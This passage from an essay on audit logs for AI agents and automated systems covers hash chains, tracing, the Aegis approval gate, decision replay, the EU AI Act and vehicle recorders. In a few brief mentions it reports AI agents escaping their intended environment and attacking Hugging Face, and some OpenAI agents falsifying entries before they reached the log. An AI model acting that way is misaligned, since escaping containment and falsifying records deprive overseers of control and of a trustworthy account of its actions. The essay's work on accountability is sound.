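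They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system followed the rule. Suppose a bank promises its clerks at least 30 seconds between a warning and the payment. If the log doesn't record when warnings appear on the screen, no number of other entries will show whether the bank kept its promise. The correct finding is "undecidable", which a hurried reader could easily misread as "no violation found".

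Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase to make missing entries easier to interpret, though they consider the problem unsolved. A regular entry confirming that a monitoring program still works would also help. At FirstEnergy, such entries would have stopped at about 14:14, and operators could have learned that their alarms had failed if a screen had shown this.

*DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's recommendation from the commitment, the event that puts it into effect. In its example, two runs of a purchasing agent both end in "approve". In one, the agent reads a current warning about the supplier, checks the budget and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the warning is out of date, the budget check times out, and someone approves the purchase informally. The two runs would look identical in a log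 that recorded only outcomes.

The distinction also helps establish when a manager could have intervened. That period starts when the recommendation appears and usually lasts at least until the commitment, so a single entry marked "approved" omits either its start or its end. Pang and colleagues also record whether the manager's authority was valid and whether it covered that particular purchase, because a rule for small orders can be in force without applying to a large one.

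Researchers, companies and government bodies that met in Singapore in May 2026 agreed on similar guidance for AI agents. Developers should log the tools an agent uses, with their inputs and results, and the agent's written reasoning, including plans it rejected. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts based on them. When several organisations' agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the records consistent. The logging guidance covers the agent well but doesn't recommend recording when an overseer saw an alert, so a company could follow it and still be unable to calculate a margin.

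### Linking an effect to its cause

Good logs from two machines are still hard to combine if nothing connects an entry in one with its effect in the other. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, gives each operation an identifier and records which operation started it. Applied to the bank, its records might look like this:

| Machine | Entry | Identifier | Started by |
|---|---|---|---|
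| Monitoring system | Raises a warning about a payment | A1 | – |
| Clerk's computer | Displays the warning | B4 | A1 |
| Clerk's computer | Clerk presses "block" | B5 | B4 |
| Payment system | Refuses the block because the payment has left | C9 | B5 |

The identifiers record the causal order of these four events, but an investigator still needs the clock offsets to work out how long the clerk had.

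The links work only if every system passes the identifier on, and a telephone call breaks the chain unless someone enters the payment's number afterwards. Even then, a link shows only that one operation started another. As *Auditable Agents* points out, an ordinary trace doesn't record what information each step relied on, so investigators have to infer it.

Identifiers can also show an outside organisation who is contacting it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, so the receiving service can check that they came from the agent. Signatures like these might have let Hugging Face learn whose agents had attacked it several days sooner. But agents that have escaped their intended environment may send requests by a route that doesn't add signatures, so their victims can't rely on them.

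### What a hash chain can and cannot show

A hash chain makes a log tamper-evident. It uses a hash function, *H*, which turns any data into a short code. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code under a good modern function. The code for each log entry depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

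*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*)

The chain starts from an agreed value, *h*(0). Here are three entries, with codes shortened and invented for the example:

| *i* | Record | Calculation | Stored code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:10, warning appears on the clerk's screen | *H*(*h*(0), record 1) | 7c1 |
| 2 | 14:03:25, clerk opens the warning | *H*(7c1, record 2) | e04 |
| 3 | 14:03:52, payment leaves | *H*(e04, record 3) | 95b |

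Suppose someone at the bank later changes the time of the warning to 14:02:40 to make the clerk look slow. An auditor who recalculates the first code now gets, say, 2d8 instead of 7c1. If the culprit replaces the stored code with 2d8, the second code no longer matches, and replacing the second makes the third wrong too. Once the culprit has replaced all three, the chain no longer ends in 95b.

Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and rebuild the chain from there onwards, and the new chain will pass every internal check. The auditor will notice only by knowing that the last code used to be 95b. The bank can guard against this with an anchor, which means sending the latest code to an outsider who keeps it.

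*Auditable Agents* ranks log protection in four levels: none, a log that only allows additions, a hash chain, and digitally signed entries. A signature lets an outsider check that someone with the right key approved an entry, but a company that holds the key can rewrite its own log and sign it again. When a company is under investigation, a hash of the log that an outsider recorded earlier is therefore probably better evidence than the company's signature.

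Even a perfect chain leaves three problems:

- If the payment system's clock was 20 seconds fast, the chain preserves the wrong time. It would equally have preserved the entries that some of OpenAI's agents falsified before the log received them.
- If an earlier warning appeared at 14:02:40 but the system never logged it, the three codes still match.
- If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain. An auditor who holds the code 95b would notice, but a bank that sends out a code only once an hour could lose almost an hour of entries without anyone being able to tell.

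### Holding an action until someone approves it

*Auditable Agents* reports tests of Aegis, a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools. Aegis checks each of the agent's commands against a set of rules before the command runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It logs the command, its inputs, the time and Aegis's decision in a signed hash chain.

| Test | Result |
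|---|---|
| 48 selected attacks | All blocked |
| 500 harmless commands | 1.2% wrongly flagged |
| Delay over 1,000 commands | Median of 8.3 milliseconds; 99% took no more than 23.1 |

The delay is tiny compared with the seconds an AI model often takes to produce an answer, so speed is a poor reason not to keep such records. The attack result is weaker evidence. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, a system that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of blocking all 48, and real attackers would adapt. The 1.2% false alarm rate may also be a bigger problem than it looks. An agent that issues 10,000 harmless commands a day would trigger about 120 false alarms, and reviewers could start approving requests without reading them.

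Holding a command can also lengthen the intervention window. If a payment can't leave until a clerk approves it, the clerk has as long as the bank is willing to wait. This works for payments and emails but not for a car about to hit someone.

Nian and colleagues tested their own tools, used only open-source systems, and didn't carry out a complete audit of a real incident. Aegis is also better at identifying the program that issued a command than at tracing the chain of people and agents that led to it. An investigator might therefore learn which agent sent an email without learning who gave it the task.

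### Recovering evidence when the log is missing

Sometimes only an agent's final text survives, for example because someone copied it into a report. A method that Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Only the Final Text Survives* can then help to show which agent wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely it is to choose particular words. An auditor with all the keys gives every token *j* a score, *x*ⱼ(*a*), for how well it fits agent *a*, then averages the scores over a stretch of *w* tokens:

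*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × (*x*ₜ(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊*w*₋₁(*a*))

The agent with the highest average score for a stretch is its likely author. The auditor marks a boundary between agents where the pattern of scores changes sharply.

*Auditable Agents* reports that in tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It did much worse at the harder task of finding the agent responsible for a failed run after the researchers had removed all the agents' names from the logs. It succeeded in about 21% to 24% of cases, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The best original result on the same collection of logs, Who&When, was 53.5% with the names in place.

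The method recovers the order of passages in a text, which may differ from the order in which the agents worked. It doesn't recover times, so it can't replace a log for determining whether someone had time to act. It works only if every agent used its key when writing the text. Nian and colleagues assume honest agents and haven't tested whether an attacker could remove the signal.

### Running a decision again

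If a log holds enough detail, investigators can replay a decision by running it again in an isolated copy of the system. Pang and colleagues use the term "replay contract" for what the copy must share with the original: the decision itself, a cut-off time for information, the rules and people's roles, the model and its settings, and the state of every tool.

Tools are the difficult part, because a replay must not send a second payment. Pang and colleagues allow three substitutes, and each answers a different question:

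| Substitute | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Return the answer recorded at the time | Would the agent do the same again with the same information? |
| Use a read-only copy of the tool | What would the agent do with the tool's current state? |
| Return an invented answer or failure | How would the agent respond if, for example, the budget check timed out? |

Replay can therefore test claims about what would have happened, much as the Task Force's simulation did for the Ohio grid. An investigator could make a warning appear ten seconds earlier and see whether the agent still went ahead.

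The result may differ each time, however, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one partly at random. Setting the randomness (called the temperature) to zero makes the model choose the most likely token, but small differences in the order of a computer's calculations can still change which token that is when the probabilities are close. The company running the model may also have updated it. Once one token differs, all the later ones can too.

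Pang and colleagues sent the same requests to two commercial models five times each to measure how often the outputs matched exactly. In a first test with 20 cases, DeepSeek's exact-repeat rate was 70%. In a second with 100 cases, the rates were 87% for DeepSeek and 96% for Kimi. The providers imposed different settings, so the test doesn't show which model is steadier. Even 96% may be too low for a long run. If each of 20 steps had an independent 96% chance of repeating, the whole run would repeat only about 44% of the time.

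Investigators should therefore replay a run many times and report how often each result occurred.

#### When a missing tool state looks harmless

Pang and colleagues also tested how much a log must contain for a program to identify which changes in a replay matter. They took 30 cases from a public record of business travel permits and inserted known changes to make 300 test cases. In 90 of these, the right answer was that there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether the change mattered.

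| Information available to the program | Unsettled cases recognised |
|---|---|
| Graph of recorded events and their links | 0 of 90 |
| The same graph and the state of the tools | 60 of 90 |
| Both of these and the results of verification checks | 90 of 90 |

With only the graph, the program classified every unsettled case as harmless. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake about their silent alarms.

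The perfect final score is less impressive because the researchers supplied the verification results as part of the test. None of the 300 cases involved a critical violation. The travel records also didn't contain prompts or grants of authority, so the researchers added such details themselves. The experiment is good evidence that investigators need a record of the tools' state, but it doesn't show how accurate the program would be after a real accident.

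In another of their tests, the result depended on one field. Every case passed the check for a valid human approval when the record included the identities of the people involved, and none passed when it didn't.

### Privacy, cost and confidentiality

Storage space is a weak reason not to keep text logs. A million tokens of English takes up about four megabytes, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would fit in little more than five gigabytes. Timestamps for each action would add little to that, so OpenAI would have saved almost no space by leaving them out. Sensor recordings and video are far larger, so companies have a better case for deleting most of those.

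Privacy is a more serious objection. A log of everything an agent reads can contain medical details, passwords and private messages, and Google has warned that logs can become a target for attackers. A record of when each employee opened each warning could also be used to monitor staff. *Auditable Agents* suggests recording selectively, encrypting sensitive data and removing private details, but concedes that it doesn't establish which of these methods would keep enough information for an audit.

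Companies can reduce the conflict by storing sensitive content separately and putting only its hash in the chain. If a privacy law requires them to delete the content, they can do so without breaking the chain. They need to add a random value to the content before hashing it, because otherwise someone could recover a short item, such as an account number, by trying every possibility.

Companies could also keep some data longer than the rest. Timestamps, identifiers, and records of warnings and approvals take little space and reveal less than full messages, so it seems reasonable to keep them for years and most content for months. But an investigator might then know exactly when a warning appeared without knowing whether its wording was clear.

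A log of an agent's reasoning may reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could use. Companies can therefore limit who sees the log, but confidentiality is a poor reason not to keep one. A company can give investigators secure access without making the sensitive details public, though it shouldn't decide alone what they may read.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in products such as medical devices. Both the providers that develop these systems and the deployers that use them have logging duties.

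Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. For most of these systems, the law doesn't specify which events or times to record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide concludes that companies should decide this from their own assessment of the risks. A company that considers human intervention important might log every warning and response, while another might record only the system's outputs.

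The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't explicitly require them to record when a match appeared or when each person confirmed it. If police wrongly stop someone after a face match, the log might show that the system ran from 9:00 to 17:00 and that two named officers confirmed the match, but not whether they had ten seconds or ten minutes to check it.

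Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their output, ignore or override it, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The article requires a real opportunity to intervene, but it doesn't require a log that would later prove there was one.

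*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors alone don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI make decisions together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between them, when someone checks the system's work, and who owns the final decision. Those entries would help an investigator considerably. The legal argument is less secure, because Article 12 leaves companies a lot of discretion. The paper also doesn't test its proposal on a working system, but illustrates it with an invented hiring process and one past court case.

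#### How long companies must keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both periods can be longer where the system's purpose or another law requires it.

Six months would have been long enough for the Lepton reversal, which Jenkins explained in under four months, but far too short for many other Horizon cases, where appeals came years or decades later. The words "under their control" can also leave gaps, because one company may hold the record of a warning while another holds the record of the action that followed, and neither has to keep the other's record.

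#### Changing a system before anyone has examined it

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents within deadlines of two to fifteen days. A provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

The provider must also investigate, but according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, it must tell the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This should discourage a company from, for example, retraining a model and leaving regulators with only the new version.

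The protection is fairly weak, since the provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. The article also doesn't explicitly require an untouched copy. OpenAI went beyond this minimum in July 2026, when it preserved the compromised server's storage before rebuilding the server.

Article 73 probably wouldn't have covered that incident, because OpenAI was testing the agents internally and hadn't put them on the market as a high-risk system. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), doesn't cover those reports.

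#### The dates as changed in 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect three days later, just before the duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026.

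| Articles | High-risk by use, such as hiring or policing | High-risk as part of a regulated product |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 14, 19 and 26 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 73 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives the date for Article 73. If that date is right, a company may already have to report incidents, more than a year before it has to keep the logs that would explain them. It isn't clear how much this early duty can achieve, because the amendment also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter as postponed, and Section 1 contains those definitions.

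Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already in use before the new dates. The Act generally applies to these systems only after a significant change to their design, though public authorities have separate deadlines.

### Vehicle recorders and the draft international standard

The AI Act leaves most road vehicles to separate rules, which are much more specific about data. The table compares what each main rule would let an investigator establish.

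| Rule | Cue | Irreversible step | Person's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | The matching input, but not when anyone saw it | No | Who verified the match, but not when |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | A request to take over, to the second | A detected collision, to the second | The driver's takeover, to the second |
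| US event data recorder rule | No | The crash, as the zero point for other times | Braking and accelerator use, every half second |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Depends on the risk assessment | Depends on the risk assessment | Depends on the risk assessment |

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires a recorder that logs when the automated system turns on or off, when it signals the driver to take over and why, when the driver overrides it, when it starts an emergency manoeuvre, and when it detects a collision. Of these rules, it comes closest to requiring the records an investigator needs to calculate a margin.

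The recorder's timestamps only have to be accurate to one second. That is enough for a normal takeover request, after which the driver usually has at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. It would have been too coarse in Tempe, where the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact and Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. All three events could have had the same timestamp. The regulation requires the recorder to show the order of events that share a timestamp, but an investigator would still not know how much time separated them.

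The recorder also logs a takeover request only if the car makes one. If the software fails to recognise a pedestrian and never asks the driver to take over, the log contains no request, even though an attentive driver could have seen her.

The US rule, Part 563, sets the minimum data a car's recorder must capture if the carmaker chooses to install one. The original version requires the car's speed, accelerator position and brake use to be recorded twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024, the US road safety regulator increased this for later vehicles to ten times a second for 20 seconds.

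Herzberg came into the driver's line of sight 5.6 seconds before impact, and the original recording would have started after that. The longer one would have covered the whole approach and timed any braking to within a tenth of a second. Neither would have shown what Vasquez could see or where she was looking, so investigators would still have needed the cameras and the visibility tests.

In 2025, ISO/IEC 24970, a planned international standard for AI system logging, reached the draft stage at which national standards bodies vote on it. The draft sets out common logging capabilities and a way to describe events, for companies to use with their own risk management. A shared format would make it easier to merge logs from different companies. Whether the logs contain a cue would still depend on whether the company had treated a late human response as a risk.

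Companies don't have to follow an ISO standard unless a law or contract requires it. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a European standard formally recognised by the EU is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. If the EU recognised a European version of ISO/IEC 24970 that didn't require companies to log when a warning appeared, a company could follow it, be presumed to comply and still have no record of when its staff could first have acted.
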